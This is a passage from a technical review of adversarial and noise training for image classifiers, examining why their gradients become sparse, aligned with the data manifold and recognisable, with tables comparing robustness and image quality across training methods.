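L-infinity adversarial training made the maps sparser on all three datasets, but also less stable by this measure. Part of the loss of stability may be an artefact, because the measure divides by the change in class scores, and adversarial training makes those scores change less when the image changes. When Bhusal and colleagues instead added Gaussian noise to the images and compared the maps directly, they found that adversarial training made the maps more stable.

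The gain in sparsity was small on ImageNette, probably because the perturbation budget there was only 1/255, compared with 0.1 on the other two datasets. The Gaussian filter inside the network, which adds no noise, recovered some of the lost stability and kept most of the sparsity. The 65 people in a user study found the resulting maps more trustworthy.

### Sparse is not the same as recognisable

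The Gini index and Hoyer sparsity depend only on the sizes of the gradient's entries, not on their positions. Randomly shuffling the pixels of a gradient that clearly outlines a bird would destroy the outline but leave both scores unchanged.

Even random noise can look sparse by these measures. A large gradient whose entries are independent Gaussian values has a Hoyer sparsity of about 0.2. Lunk and colleagues trained two-layer networks to distinguish frogs from ships and measured 0.12 after ordinary training, 0.20 after adversarial training and 0.22 after training with their variant. Both alternatives therefore increased sparsity, but to about the level of random noise.

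A gradient can also be recognisable without being sparse. In the two-Gaussian example, heavy noise turns the gradient towards μ, and for images μ may spread over most pixels. Santurkar and colleagues generated recognisable images with an L2-trained classifier, although L2 budgets did not raise Hoyer sparsity on CIFAR-10. Kaur and colleagues painted objects with a smoothed network whose training put no L1 penalty on the gradient.

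A user study also supports the distinction. *Sparse Visual Counterfactual Explanations in Image Space* (Boreiko, Augustin and colleagues, 2022) used one robust ImageNet network to change photographs towards other classes, limiting the size of the change in three norms. The L1 limit gave the sparsest changes and often altered single pixels to extreme colours. Eighteen machine-learning researchers found meaningful features of the target class in 37.5 per cent of these images, compared with 64.0 per cent under the L2 limit. An intermediate norm, L1.5, scored 63.1 per cent and produced the most realistic images, so some sparsity did no harm. The study varied the norm used to limit the change, not the norm used in training, but it shows that a sparser change can be harder to recognise.

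### Which norm produces better images?

Many demonstrations of painting used L2-trained networks. *Adversarial Robustness on In- and Out-Distribution Improves Explainability* (2020), for example, treats L2 robustness as a requirement for changing an image's class meaningfully. Boreiko and colleagues compared the training norms directly. They changed images towards a target class, within an L2 distance of 12 for ImageNet and 2.5 for CIFAR-10, and scored the results with the Fréchet Inception Distance (lower is better). The table averages the scores for images that started as test photographs and images that started outside the training distribution. Accuracies are in per cent, and the L2 attacks have a budget of 2 on ImageNet and 0.5 on CIFAR-10.

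| Dataset and training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under L2 attack | Fréchet distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ordinary | 76.0 | 0.0 | 40.1 |
| ImageNet, L2 budget of 3 | 57.9 | 45.7 | 15.6 |
| ImageNet, L-infinity budget of 4/255 | 62.4 | 18.3 | 22.0 |
| ImageNet, L-infinity, then several norms | 57.6 | 44.5 | 15.6 |
| CIFAR-10, L2 budget of 0.1 | 91.6 | 61.8 | 34.3 |
| CIFAR-10, L2 budget of 0.5 | 88.8 | 68.6 | 31.7 |
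| CIFAR-10, L2 budget of 1 | 80.6 | 65.3 | 31.9 |
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity budget of 8/255 | 82.8 | 59.9 | 40.5 |

The L2-trained networks did better on both datasets. On ImageNet, this may simply be because the L-infinity network was much less robust to L2 attacks. One more epoch of training against attacks in several norms removed both differences.

Strength is a less convincing explanation on CIFAR-10. The L2 network with a budget of 0.1 was about as robust to L2 attacks as the L-infinity network, and the L2 network with a budget of 1 had similar clean accuracy, yet both produced better images than the L-infinity network. However, limiting the image changes in the L2 norm may favour networks trained in that norm. The L2 networks still produced better images under an L1.5 limit, but Boreiko and colleagues did not try an L-infinity limit. The norm seems to affect image quality, but training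 with either norm gives much better images than ordinary training.

One result from the same paper suggests that noise training and L2 adversarial training produce different images, which counts against the idea that the two kinds of training are similar. Boreiko and colleagues included a CIFAR-10 network trained with additive noise using stability training, which penalises predictions that change when noise is added. The network kept 71.4 per cent accuracy under L2 attacks, more than any of the L2-trained networks in the table, though it was larger. Its images, however, changed very little and showed few features of the target class.

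The Fréchet distance doesn't show this failure clearly. The network's average of 30.5 was within the range of the large L2-trained networks in the same comparison, partly because barely altered photographs still look real. The result doesn't contradict the painting experiment by Kaur and colleagues, who averaged gradients over noisy copies and let the image move a distance of 40. The limit of 2.5 on CIFAR-10 corresponds to only about 17.5 on their images after adjusting for resolution, so either the averaging or the larger change could explain why their noise-trained network produced recognisable objects.

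## Does off-manifold robustness explain both?

Noise training and adversarial training penalise the gradient differently, but the models they produce could share a property that makes their gradients recognisable. Srinivas and colleagues made the most developed case for this view in 2023. They proposed that the property is off-manifold robustness, meaning that the models are less sensitive to changes that leave the set of natural images than to changes within it.

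### On and off the manifold

The proposal treats natural photographs as points on a smooth curved surface in pixel space, the data manifold, which has far fewer dimensions than there are pixels. Turning a dog's head or dimming the light moves an image along the surface. Near any image x, the surface is almost flat, and the flat space that touches it at x is the tangent space. A small change within the tangent space gives another plausible photograph, while one perpendicular to it gives an image no camera would record.

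Let P be the matrix that projects a change onto the tangent space, and let P⊥ be the matrix that keeps only the perpendicular part. Srinivas and colleagues call a function f off-manifold robust if the ratio

E( f(x + P⊥u) − f(x) )² / E( f(x + u) − f(x) )²

is small, where u is Gaussian noise. They call its gradient g on-manifold aligned if ‖P⊥g‖² / ‖g‖² is small, which means that little of the gradient's squared length is perpendicular to the surface.

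Their first theorem is that the two ratios are equal in the limit of small noise. In that limit, f(x + u) − f(x) is gᵀu, and its mean square is σ²‖g‖². The perpendicular part of the noise alone changes f by gᵀP⊥u, which equals (P⊥g)ᵀu and has mean square σ²‖P⊥g‖². Dividing the second mean square by the first gives the share of the gradient that is perpendicular.

For small noise, the theorem amounts to one fact about the gradient stated in two ways, since a function that barely responds to perpendicular changes has a gradient with barely any perpendicular part. The proof works for every smooth function and any choice of directions, so it can't explain why robust training would favour directions in the tangent space, or why people would recognise a gradient that lies there.

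Srinivas and colleagues offer a hypothesis about recognition that some evidence supports. *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations*, an earlier study, estimated the surface for handwritten characters, CIFAR-10 and two kinds of medical image. The closer an explanation map was to the tangent space, the more recognisable it tended to be. Adversarial training moved gradients towards the tangent space, and SmoothGrad maps were also closer to it than raw gradients.

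### The gradient of the best possible classifier

The next step is to show that an ideal classifier has the property. A Bayes-optimal classifier outputs the true probability of each class given the image. By Bayes' rule, if the classes are equally common,

∇log p(i|x) = ∇log p(x|i) − Σⱼ p(j|x) ∇log p(x|j)

Each term on the right contains the gradient of a log density, called a score (different from a class score). Srinivas and colleagues argue that these scores all lie in the tangent space because the densities define the surface, so any weighted sum of them also lies there.

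The ideal classifier is undefined off the surface, because images there have probability zero. The paper avoids this problem by using a slightly perturbed data distribution that is positive everywhere. At a point off the surface, each class's score then also has a part that points back towards the surface. This part cancels in the formula if all the classes lie on one flat surface, because it is then the same for every class, but it does not cancel if they lie on separate surfaces.

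In a photograph of a bird, some pixels carry information about the class (the signal) and others, such as the sky, may not (the distractor). Formally, the distractor is the largest set of pixels whose values are statistically independent of the class. The paper's second theorem states that an ideal classifier's gradient is zero on the distractor, so the gradient lies on a smaller "signal manifold". This would explain why robust gradients highlight the bird and leave out the sky.

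The proof needs a stronger condition than the definition provides. Suppose an object's brightness is its class (+1 or −1) plus the room light's brightness plus a little noise, and the background's brightness is just the room light's. The background is independent of the class, so it counts as a distractor. But the best classifier subtracts the background from the object to cancel the lighting, so its gradient points along (1, −1), with as much weight on the background as on the object. The theorem holds if signal and distractor vary independently within each class.

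Srinivas and colleagues also note that some tasks have no distractor. When there are many varied classes, even the background is correlated with the label, so the signal manifold is the whole data manifold.

### Why robust training might produce the property

Neither training method uses any information about where the surface is, and both Gaussian noise and L2 budgets treat all directions alike. Srinivas and colleagues answer that the ordinary loss does not, because all the training images lie on the surface. The squared L2 norm of the gradient splits into two parts:

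‖g‖² = ‖Pg‖² + ‖P⊥g‖²

A network under such a penalty should lose the perpendicular part of its gradient first, because that part can shrink without changing the classifier's outputs on natural images. Shrinking the part along the manifold makes the classifier less sensitive to differences between natural images, which eventually reduces accuracy.

Ordinary training leaves that part in place. *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (2023) proved that a small network trained on data in a flat subspace has a large gradient perpendicular to it, and that this gradient is larger when the subspace has fewer dimensions. *Explaining high-dimensional text classifiers* (2023) points out that the perpendicular gradient hardly changes from its random starting value. This is because each training step adds a weighted sum of training images to a first-layer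 unit's weights, and those images have no perpendicular component. Noisy and adversarial images do have one, so both methods can change the perpendicular part of the weights.

If the surface is exactly flat, the argument extends to perturbations of any size. Any classifier can be modified to project each image onto the surface before classifying it, which doesn't change its outputs on natural images. A perturbation then affects the modified classifier only through its projection. That projection is no larger than the perturbation, so an L2 adversary could already have used it against the original classifier. The modification therefore can't increase the worst-case loss.

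For noise training, the new classifier instead averages the old classifier's class scores over the perpendicular part of the noise. Cross-entropy is convex in the class scores, so the loss of the averaged scores is at most the average loss, and it is strictly lower if the old classifier's probabilities depended on the perpendicular part.

In this idealised case, the two methods have a common reason to remove the perpendicular gradient. Both evaluate the loss at points off the surface, where the label still depends only on the position along it. But noise always penalises perpendicular sensitivity, while an L2 adversary penalises it only where it raises the worst-case loss.

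### Where the argument fails

The argument depends on the L2 norm. An L-infinity budget penalises the gradient's L1 norm, which doesn't split into on-manifold and off-manifold parts. Suppose images have two pixels, natural images lie on a line in the direction (0.8, 0.6), and a class score must rise by 1 for each unit moved along that line. The gradient (0.8, 0.6) does this, points along the line and has an L1 norm of 1.4. The gradient (1.25, 0) gives the same rise, because 1.25 × 0.8 = 1, but its L1 norm is 1.25. The L1 penalty therefore favours the second gradient, although 36 per cent of its squared length is perpendicular to the line.

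Real networks trained with this penalty still have recognisable gradients. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues penalised the L1 norm on ImageNet and got gradients that followed edges as closely as those from adversarial training. Either the part of the gradient perpendicular to the tangent space is small in practice, or a gradient can follow edges even when that part is large.

Off-manifold robustness probably also reduces accuracy in some cases. *Adversarial Vulnerability as a Consequence of On-Manifold Inseparibility* (2024) uses "off-manifold" more broadly, for directions in which the data vary little. If the classes overlap along the manifold, the best classifier has to use those directions to tell them apart.

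The earlier two-Gaussian example is of this kind, because its faint feature varies so little that it is nearly an off-manifold direction. The best ordinary classifier relies heavily on this feature and gets 98.7 per cent of images right, compared with 84.1 per cent for a classifier that uses only the strong feature. Noise training with σ = 0.5, or L2 adversarial training with the matching budget of 0.28, reduces accuracy to 88.2 per cent. Nearly all of that loss comes from giving less weight to the faint feature.

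Something similar may happen with real images. *Improving Clean Accuracy via a Tangent-Space Perspective on Adversarial Training* (2024) reports that adversarial examples with large perpendicular components can significantly distort the decision boundary. Its training method accounts for the tangential component of each adversarial example, and it raised accuracy on clean images without reducing robustness. This improvement suggests that removing perpendicular sensitivity can lower clean accuracy.

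### The CIFAR-10 experiments

Srinivas and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with four objectives, each at many strengths, and repeated the training with ten random seeds. The objectives were a penalty on the squared L2 norm of the gradient, noise training, L2 adversarial training, and a smoothness penalty, which adds

λ E‖f(x + η) − f(x)‖²

to the loss, where f gives the class probabilities. The smoothness penalty uses random noise like noise training, but it punishes any change in the output, whether or not the change makes the prediction worse.

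To estimate the tangent space, they trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses each image to 128 numbers and reconstructs it. A slight change to each number moves the reconstruction in a different direction, and they took the space spanned by these 128 directions as the tangent space at that image. They then changed each image by a fixed amount, about a tenth of its size, in a random direction either within this space or perpendicular to it. They measured the classifier's sensitivity to each kind of change by summing the absolute changes in its class probabilities.

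They measured alignment by comparing the network's gradient with the score of the data, which they estimated with a diffusion model. If D(x, σ) is the model's guess at the clean version of an image x with noise of level σ, the score is

(D(x, σ) − x) / σ²

The comparison used LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity), which passes two images through AlexNet, an early image network, and compares the internal activations they produce. With this measure, alignment could be plotted as a curve.

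The curves had much the same shape for all four objectives. With little or no robust training, networks were more sensitive to changes perpendicular to the surface than to changes along it. As training became stronger, perpendicular sensitivity fell steadily while sensitivity along the surface stayed roughly constant, and the gradients became more similar to the score. Beyond some strength, sensitivity along the surface also fell, accuracy dropped steeply, and the gradients became less similar to the score. Sample gradients for each objective likewise changed from static to recognisable content, then became unrecognisable again.

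Srinivas and colleagues distinguish three regimes on this basis:

- Weakly robust networks are accurate but still sensitive to perpendicular changes.
- "Bayes-aligned" networks are accurate and off-manifold robust, and these have the aligned gradients.
- Excessively robust networks ignore real differences between images and are inaccurate.

They conclude that robustness benchmarks should not reward a network for being more robust than the ideal classifier.

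These gradients almost certainly came from clean images. The paper's description of them specifies the classes and the use of values before the softmax but mentions no added noise, though it doesn't explicitly say the inputs were clean. If they were, this is the best quantitative evidence that noise training aligns the plain gradient.

The evidence beyond CIFAR-10 covers only adversarial training. Srinivas and colleagues used adversarially trained ImageNet networks that others had released, and trained their own on a version of ImageNet reduced to 64 by 64 pixels. Alignment rose with the budget on both datasets, but on the reduced version it fell again when the training was excessive.

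They also tested the signal manifold by placing a letter A above or below each handwritten digit. An ordinary network was more robust to noise on the letter than on the digit, and the difference was much larger for an adversarially trained network. That test didn't include a noise-trained network either.

### What the curves measure

The experimental test for off-manifold robustness is easier to pass than the definition suggests. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, so a gradient pointing in a random direction has 128/3,072 of its squared length, or 4.2 per cent, in the 128-dimensional tangent space. Because the experiment used changes of equal length, a network with such a gradient would be equally sensitive to changes along the surface and perpendicular to it. The two curves therefore cross as soon as the tangent space contains more than 4.2 per cent of the gradient's squared length. For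 it to contain half, the network would have to be about 4.8 times as sensitive along the surface as perpendicular to it.

Ordinary networks score at or below chance on this scale. *Generative Model Inversion Through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis* (Peng, Han and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar measurement for face images, the cosine of the angle between the loss gradient and a tangent space taken from an image generator. The square of this cosine is the share of the gradient that lies in the tangent space. A random vector has a cosine of about √(k/d), where k is the dimension of the surface, and ordinary networks scored only slightly higher. A robust network can therefore have a far larger share of its gradient in the tangent space than an ordinary one and still have most of its gradient off the manifold.

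The flat part of the on-manifold curve is also hard to interpret, because it shows changes in probabilities. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) notes that robust networks typically give correctly classified CIFAR-10 images a probability of 60 to 70 per cent, while ordinary networks often give 95 per cent or more. With two classes, the probability changes p(1 − p) times as fast as the difference between the class scores, a factor of 0.05 at 95 per cent and 0.23 at 65 per cent. The sensitivity of the class scores could therefore fall nearly fivefold while the sensitivity of the probability stays constant. Comparing on-manifold with off-manifold changes is safer, since the factor is the same for both.

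A more serious problem is that the two sets of curves show different quantities. The sensitivity curves are for probabilities, but the CIFAR-10 alignment curves are for the sum of the gradients of all ten class scores, taken before the softmax. That sum can change without any change in the probabilities, so the theorem does not connect the two. (Summing the gradients of the probabilities instead would not help, because they always sum to zero.) Srinivas and colleagues got the same qualitative result with the gradient of the predicted class's score alone, but that gradient can also change without any change in the probabilities.

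The theory therefore does not predict that the two sets of curves will agree, as they do in trained networks. They probably agree because a network calculates all its class scores from the same internal features. If robust training makes those features less sensitive to noise, every class score becomes less sensitive to it too.

The measurement may also not be fair to both methods. Its score comes from a denoiser and so describes the blurred data distribution, which also determines the function that noise training aims for. Adversarial training has no such built-in connection. Srinivas and colleagues chose the denoiser's noise level for the visual quality of its scores before they ran any comparison, so they did not tune it to favour one method. Repeating the measurement with the denoiser at several noise levels would help check for bias. If the best training noise rose and fell with the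 denoiser's noise while the best adversarial budget stayed the same, the measurement would partly reflect the match between the two noise levels.

The score also differs from what the theory says an ideal classifier's gradient should be. Srinivas and colleagues justify it as a substitute because both lie on the same manifold, but that doesn't make them aligned. Two random vectors in a 128-dimensional space are usually close to perpendicular, with a cosine of about 0.09 in magnitude. The score also includes the distractor, which the ideal gradient is supposed to leave out.

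### A shared property or a shared cause?

Even with a perfect measure, similar curves would show only that the trained networks share a property, not how they acquired it. Ganz and colleagues trained networks directly to have aligned gradients, without noise or attacks, and the networks became robust. Training for either robustness or alignment evidently tends to produce both, so finding both in two networks is little evidence of how either network acquired them.

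Srinivas and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rigorously explain why robust training produces off-manifold robustness, but they suggest that their penalty argument could be made precise for a simple class of models. *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* contains the closest result since then, a theorem that adversarial training selects a classifier with a small gradient from among equally accurate ones. This kind of selection could help explain off-manifold robustness, because many classifiers agree on the manifold but differ off it. However, the theorem's density assumption leaves no off-manifold directions, and the theorem does not cover noise training.

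Later work has mostly used the explanation rather than tested it. *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (2026), which looks for realistic ways to change an image's class, cites it as the reason why robust networks' gradients follow the data manifold. The paper describes the result as applying to classifiers trained to be more robust off the manifold than on it. Neither noise training nor standard adversarial training does that explicitly, and there is no proof that either does so in effect.

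*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) offers a rival explanation that doesn't involve the manifold. It studies superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions by letting them overlap. Adversarially trained networks dropped the features that an attack could easily flip, and the paper suggests this was because every flipped feature adds to the loss. A faint feature can be easy to flip even if it varies along the manifold, so this explanation and off-manifold robustness predict that networks will drop different features. This explanation is also specific to attacks, because moderate random noise rarely flips a feature that many pixels support, whereas an attack can change all those pixels together.

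*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* raises a different difficulty. It finds that the set of inputs a network assigns to a class with more than 90 per cent confidence has fewer dimensions in more robust networks. If a network ignored every perpendicular change, this set would have many dimensions, because one could add any amount of perpendicular static to a picture of a dog and the network would still confidently classify it as a dog. Off-manifold robustness can therefore describe robust networks only close to natural images. That is enough to explain why a gradient highlights a bird in a photograph. It is less help in explaining painting, which often starts from a random image, where there is no meaningful tangent space and the gradient has to lead back towards the surface.

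To look for a common cause, researchers could train some networks with noise only along the estimated tangent space and others with noise only perpendicular to it, then do the same with adversarial perturbations. If the penalty argument is right, perpendicular perturbations alone should align the gradients under both methods, with little loss of accuracy.

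## Does each method turn the classifier into a model of the data?

Off-manifold robustness is a property of trained networks, so it doesn't explain why two different methods would produce it. Another approach is to compare the functions the two methods would learn with unlimited data and capacity. If these functions were the same, the gradients would be aligned for the same reason even though the penalties differ.

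### What noise training aims at

The ideal noise-trained classifier gives the true probability of each class given the noisy image. Write p_σ(x) for the density of the blurred data distribution and p_σ(x|y) for the density of class y within it. How common a class is does not depend on the image, so taking logarithms in Bayes' rule and differentiating gives

∇log p_σ(y|x) = ∇log p_σ(x|y) − ∇log p_σ(x)

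The ideal gradient is the score of the class minus the score of all images together.

The blurred density is an average of Gaussians, one centred on each clean image x₀. Differentiating such a Gaussian multiplies it by (x₀ − x)/σ², so the score is the average of this factor over the clean images that could have produced x:

∇log p_σ(x) = (D(x) − x) / σ²

Here D(x) is the denoised image, meaning the average clean image given x. If D(x, y) is the same average within class y, the noisy image cancels in the subtraction:

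∇log p_σ(y|x) = (D(x, y) − D(x)) / σ²

The gradient therefore shows how the best reconstruction of the image would change if we learned its class. If a noisy photograph could show a dog or a cat, the gradient for "dog" adds the features that a dog would have in that picture but a cat wouldn't. In the two-Gaussian example, the difference between the two classes' denoised images, divided by σ², is 2(Σ + σ²I)⁻¹μ, which points in the same direction as the weights found earlier.

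This formula suggests a better yardstick for alignment than the score that Srinivas and colleagues used, which contains no information about the class.

Even an ideal noise-trained classifier is only a partial model of the data, because it represents how the classes differ but not how common each image is. If some images became rarer by the same factor in every class, the density would change but the class probabilities would stay the same.

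### What the noise level does to the ideal gradient

For a finite training set, D(x) is a weighted average of the training images x₀, with weights proportional to exp(−‖x − x₀‖²/2σ²). A larger σ gives relatively more weight to images far from x.

Under very heavy noise, all the weights are nearly equal, so D(x, y) approaches the average image of class y. The gradient approaches that average minus the average of all images, which is the same blurry image for every input.

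Under very light noise, the nearest training image gets nearly all the weight. At a training photograph of a dog, D(x) is that photograph, and the denoised image for "cat" is the most similar cat photograph in the training set. The gradient towards "cat" is the cat photograph minus the dog photograph, which looks like a double exposure. The gradient for the correct class nearly vanishes, because knowing the label doesn't change the denoised image.

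At intermediate noise levels, the weights cover many similar images, and the gradient shows the features that the noise leaves uncertain. A real network generalises between images, so it won't reproduce these weights exactly, but the trend matches the larger features that Kaur and colleagues saw at higher noise levels. It also fits the finding that alignment peaks at intermediate noise.

### A theorem with an awkward sign

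Pang and colleagues proved a theorem that they read as evidence that noise training aligns gradients with the data. It gives the rate at which a fixed network's average loss R rises with the noise variance:

dR/d(σ²) = ½ E[ ∇log p(y|x)ᵀ ∇log p_σ(x|y) ]

Here p(y|x) is the network's own probability, and the average is over noisy images and their labels. The proof uses the heat equation for the blurred density, followed by integration by parts. It assumes that a boundary term vanishes far from the data, a mild assumption because the density of blurred images falls off like a Gaussian. For small σ, noise training adds σ²/2 times the average inner product to the ordinary loss. This small-σ result also requires the clean images to have a smooth density, which they don't have if they lie on a thin surface.

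Training minimises the loss, so the added term favours a negative inner product. As Pang and colleagues note, this pushes the network's gradient against the class score. But the ideal gradient points along the class score on average. Inserting the difference of scores into the theorem makes the average inner product equal to the average squared length of ∇log p(y|x), which is never negative.

That squared length is Bishop's penalty. For a general network, integrating by parts a second time turns the theorem's right-hand side into half the average trace of the Hessian, which is the curvature penalty derived earlier. So the theorem describes how noise shrinks the gradient, but the gradient's recognisable content has to come from fitting the labels of noisy images.

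Pang and colleagues also give a variant of the loss that reverses the sign of the added term. Training networks with each sign would directly test whether the term helps or hinders alignment.

### Adversarial training has no such formula

Nobody has a general formula for the ideal adversarially trained classifier, and Pang and colleagues remark that one is hard to derive even for toy data. In a one-dimensional demonstration with 60,000 training examples and a perturbation budget of 1, adversarial training produced probabilities visibly smoother than the true ones. This happens because the loss trains the classifier to output the class probabilities at x for every point within the budget of x, even where the true probabilities differ.

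They proposed a different error that compares the network with the true probabilities at the perturbed point. For small budgets it equals the ordinary error plus

2ε E‖∇p_true(y|x) − ∇p(y|x)‖*

where y is the most likely class and the norm is the dual norm. The derivation assumes that the network underestimates that class and overestimates all the others. Minimising this error would draw the network's gradient towards the true one.

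However, the connection to standard adversarial training is weak. The standard adversarial loss only bounds the distance between the new error and a constant, which measures how much the true probabilities vary within the budget. Reducing the loss therefore pushes the new error towards that constant rather than zero. Training labels are also certain, so treating them as the true probabilities makes their gradient zero and turns the extra term into an ordinary gradient penalty.

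### Reading a classifier as a density

A more ambitious account holds that adversarial training makes the classifier a model of the images themselves. It starts from an idea that Grathwohl and colleagues put forward in 2019, and that Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Energy-Based Models via Adversarial Training*, restate. The class scores of any classifier define a joint density of images and labels:

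p(x, y) = exp z(y) / Z

Z is an unknown constant that makes the total probability 1. Summing p(x, y) over classes gives a density of images, p(x) = Σₖ exp z(k) / Z. The energy is the negative logarithm of this density without the constant, so probable images have low energy. Dividing p(x, y) by p(x) returns the usual softmax.

Fitting such a model by maximum likelihood alternates between two steps:

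1. Draw images from the current model with Langevin dynamics, which starts from random noise and repeatedly moves the image in the direction that raises log p(x), adding fresh noise each time.
2. Update the weights to raise the density at real images and lower it at the drawn ones.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Contrastive Energy-based Model for Understanding the Generative Ability*, argued that adversarial training approximates both steps. An attack follows the loss gradient,

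Σₖ p(k) ∇z(k) − ∇z(y)

The sum is the gradient of log p(x), so it moves the image towards higher probability under the model. The other term moves the image away from the correct class.

Wang and colleagues split the likelihood update for the weights into two parts by adding and subtracting the correct class's score at the adversarial image. The consistency part raises the correct class's score at the real image relative to its score at the adversarial image. The contrastive part is the same as the adversarial training update. Standard adversarial training therefore leaves out the consistency part, and Wang and colleagues call it biased maximum likelihood. Ordinary training corresponds to using real images in place of images drawn from the model, so it never corrects the model's density away from the real images.

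Some measurements agree with this picture. Jiang, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) observe in *Your Classifier Can Do More* that adversarial examples tend to have high energy, and that adversarial training brings their energy close to that of clean images. *Towards Understanding the Generative Capability of Adversarially Robust Classifiers* (2021) likewise links robust classifiers' ability to generate images to a flatter energy around real images.

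### Where the account is only an analogy

An attack is a poor way to draw samples. It starts at a real image, stays close to that image, adds no noise after its starting point and moves away from the label. In the network that Wang and colleagues studied, seven steps could take a CIFAR-10 image no farther than an L2 distance of 0.5. The attack therefore cannot reach static far from any photograph, even if the model gives that static high density.

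A deeper problem with this account is that the adversarial loss cannot determine the density. Adding the same function g(x) to every class score leaves the loss unchanged but multiplies the density by exp g(x), which can make any chosen image the most probable. The consistency part of the likelihood update could constrain g, but adversarial training drops that part.

*Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) sets out the split in the likelihood that makes this clear:

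log p(x, y) = log p(y|x) + log p(x)

Like ordinary training, adversarial training optimizes only log p(y|x). A trained network might still have a sensible density over inputs because it computes all its class scores from shared features, but the loss would not be the cause.

Image generation can test whether the model's density is meaningful. Generating an image by raising a class's log-probability follows the gradient ∇z(y) − Σₖ p(k)∇z(k). The first term raises the class score, and subtracting the sum lowers the model's density. If the density is meaningful, removing the sum should improve the images, and adding it instead of subtracting it should improve them further. Wang and colleagues found this order on CIFAR-10, but the differences were small. The Inception Score rose from 9.26 to 9.77 and then 9.80, and the Fréchet distance fell from 56.7 to 56.3 and then 55.9.

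*Enhancing Consistency-Based Image Generation via Adversarialy-Trained Classification and Energy-Based Discrimination* (2024) ran a different test, replacing the projected gradient descent attack with proper sampling by Langevin dynamics. Langevin dynamics produced better images from a trained network, but when used in training it gave less robustness and had trouble converging. If attacks helped only because they resemble samples, real samples should have done at least as well. The convergence trouble makes this evidence inconclusive, since Langevin training of energy models is notoriously unstable.

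### Adding the missing part

If adversarial training already made a classifier a good model of images, explicitly training it to model their density should add little. The evidence comes from two papers with the same first author.

In *Learning Energy-Based Models With Adversarial Training*, Yin, Li and Rohde (2022) trained a network with a single output to tell real images from other images that an attack had altered to look real. They proved that with unlimited perturbations, the ideal output is ½ wherever real images occur and at most ½ elsewhere. The network learns which images are possible but not which are common. When they trained it on points from a two-dimensional Gaussian, the output was nearly flat across the data, although the points were much denser at the centre than at the edge.

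Yin, Zhang and colleagues combined this objective with ordinary adversarial training. Their network learns to resist attacks on real images and to assign lower density to unrelated photographs that have been altered, over a set number of steps, to raise that density. The table gives accuracies in per cent, with L2 attack budgets of 0.5 on CIFAR-10 and 3 on ImageNet. Lower Fréchet distances are better.

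| Dataset and training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Fréchet distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, energy model with Langevin sampling | 92.9 | 40.5 | 38.4 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial | 92.4 | 75.7 | 28.4 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial and density, 40 steps | 91.9 | 75.8 | 9.1 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial and density, 50 steps | 90.7 | 74.7 | 7.6 |
| ImageNet ResNet-50, adversarial | 64.9 | 40.0 | 15.1 |
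| ImageNet ResNet-50, adversarial and density, 15 steps | 61.3 | 40.0 | 6.9 |
| ImageNet ResNet-50, adversarial and density, 30 steps | 56.0 | 37.1 | 5.3 |

With the shorter searches, the Fréchet distance fell by more than half, so adversarial training had evidently left much of the density unlearned. Learning it did not change the classifier's robustness. Longer searches improved the images further but lowered both accuracies. A larger network reached a Fréchet distance of 3.29 on ImageNet, about the same as a strong specialised image generator.

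Jiang and colleagues trained a joint model of clean images, adversarial images and labels. Their method also adds explicit density training to adversarial training. They report leading robustness on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and subsets of ImageNet, with accuracy close to that of ordinarily trained classifiers.

The counterpart for noise training is *EGC* (2023), a network that classifies noisy images and uses its backward pass to compute the score for denoising them. The denoising objective determines the common function g, which noise training alone does not. In the comparison by Yin, Zhang and colleagues, EGC reached 78.9 per cent accuracy on ImageNet and a Fréchet distance of 6.05, but only 13.6 per cent accuracy under attack. A good model of noisy images can therefore be a fragile classifier of clean ones. This is probably because EGC covers a range of noise levels, and its behaviour on clean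 images reflects the lightest noise.

### Training for the gradient itself

To train networks directly for aligned gradients, Ganz and colleagues used only clean images and added a penalty to the cross-entropy:

λ Σₖ [1 − cos(∇z(k), g(x, k))]

The cosine compares the direction of each class-score gradient with a target g and ignores its length, so the penalty does not directly shrink the gradient. They tried four targets:

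- An arbitrary training image of class k, minus x.
- The average image of class k, minus x.
- The most similar image of class k from a limited set, minus x.
- The score of class k minus the score of all images, both from a diffusion model at a medium noise level.

The difference of scores is the ideal gradient for noise training. At very low noise, it comes close to the most-similar-image target. Ganz and colleagues saw the same dependence on σ when they chose the diffusion model's noise level. The gradients were unrelated to the image when there was too much noise and had no recognisable content when there was too little.

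The table shows accuracies in per cent on CIFAR-10 for a ResNet-18 and a vision transformer trained from scratch. The attacks have an L2 budget of 0.5.

| Training | ResNet, clean | ResNet, attacked | Transformer, clean | Transformer, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.6 | 0.0 | 80.5 | 0.9 |
| Arbitrary image | 79.5 | 46.6 | 78.1 | 15.5 |
| Class average | 81.4 | 47.3 | 79.0 | 13.7 |
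| Most similar image | 80.7 | 42.1 | 79.0 | 13.9 |
| Difference of scores | 78.6 | 55.4 | 85.8 | 61.0 |
| Adversarial, L2 | 86.8 | 60.8 | 72.8 | 43.0 |

Training the ResNet to match the difference of scores gave most of the robustness of adversarial training but lowered clean accuracy more. On the transformer, it beat adversarial training on both measures. On STL, which has larger images but only 5,000 of them for training, score training reached 66.0 per cent accuracy under attack, compared with 46.0 for L2 adversarial training. On CIFAR-100, the figures were 29.3 and 30.5. Against attacks twice as large, the score-trained ResNet reached 30.4 per cent, compared with 18.8 for the adversarially trained one.

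These results show that alignment is more than a by-product of robustness. A larger λ gave clearer gradients and more robustness, and adding the penalty to L2 adversarial training raised accuracy under attack from 60.8 to 61.7 per cent.

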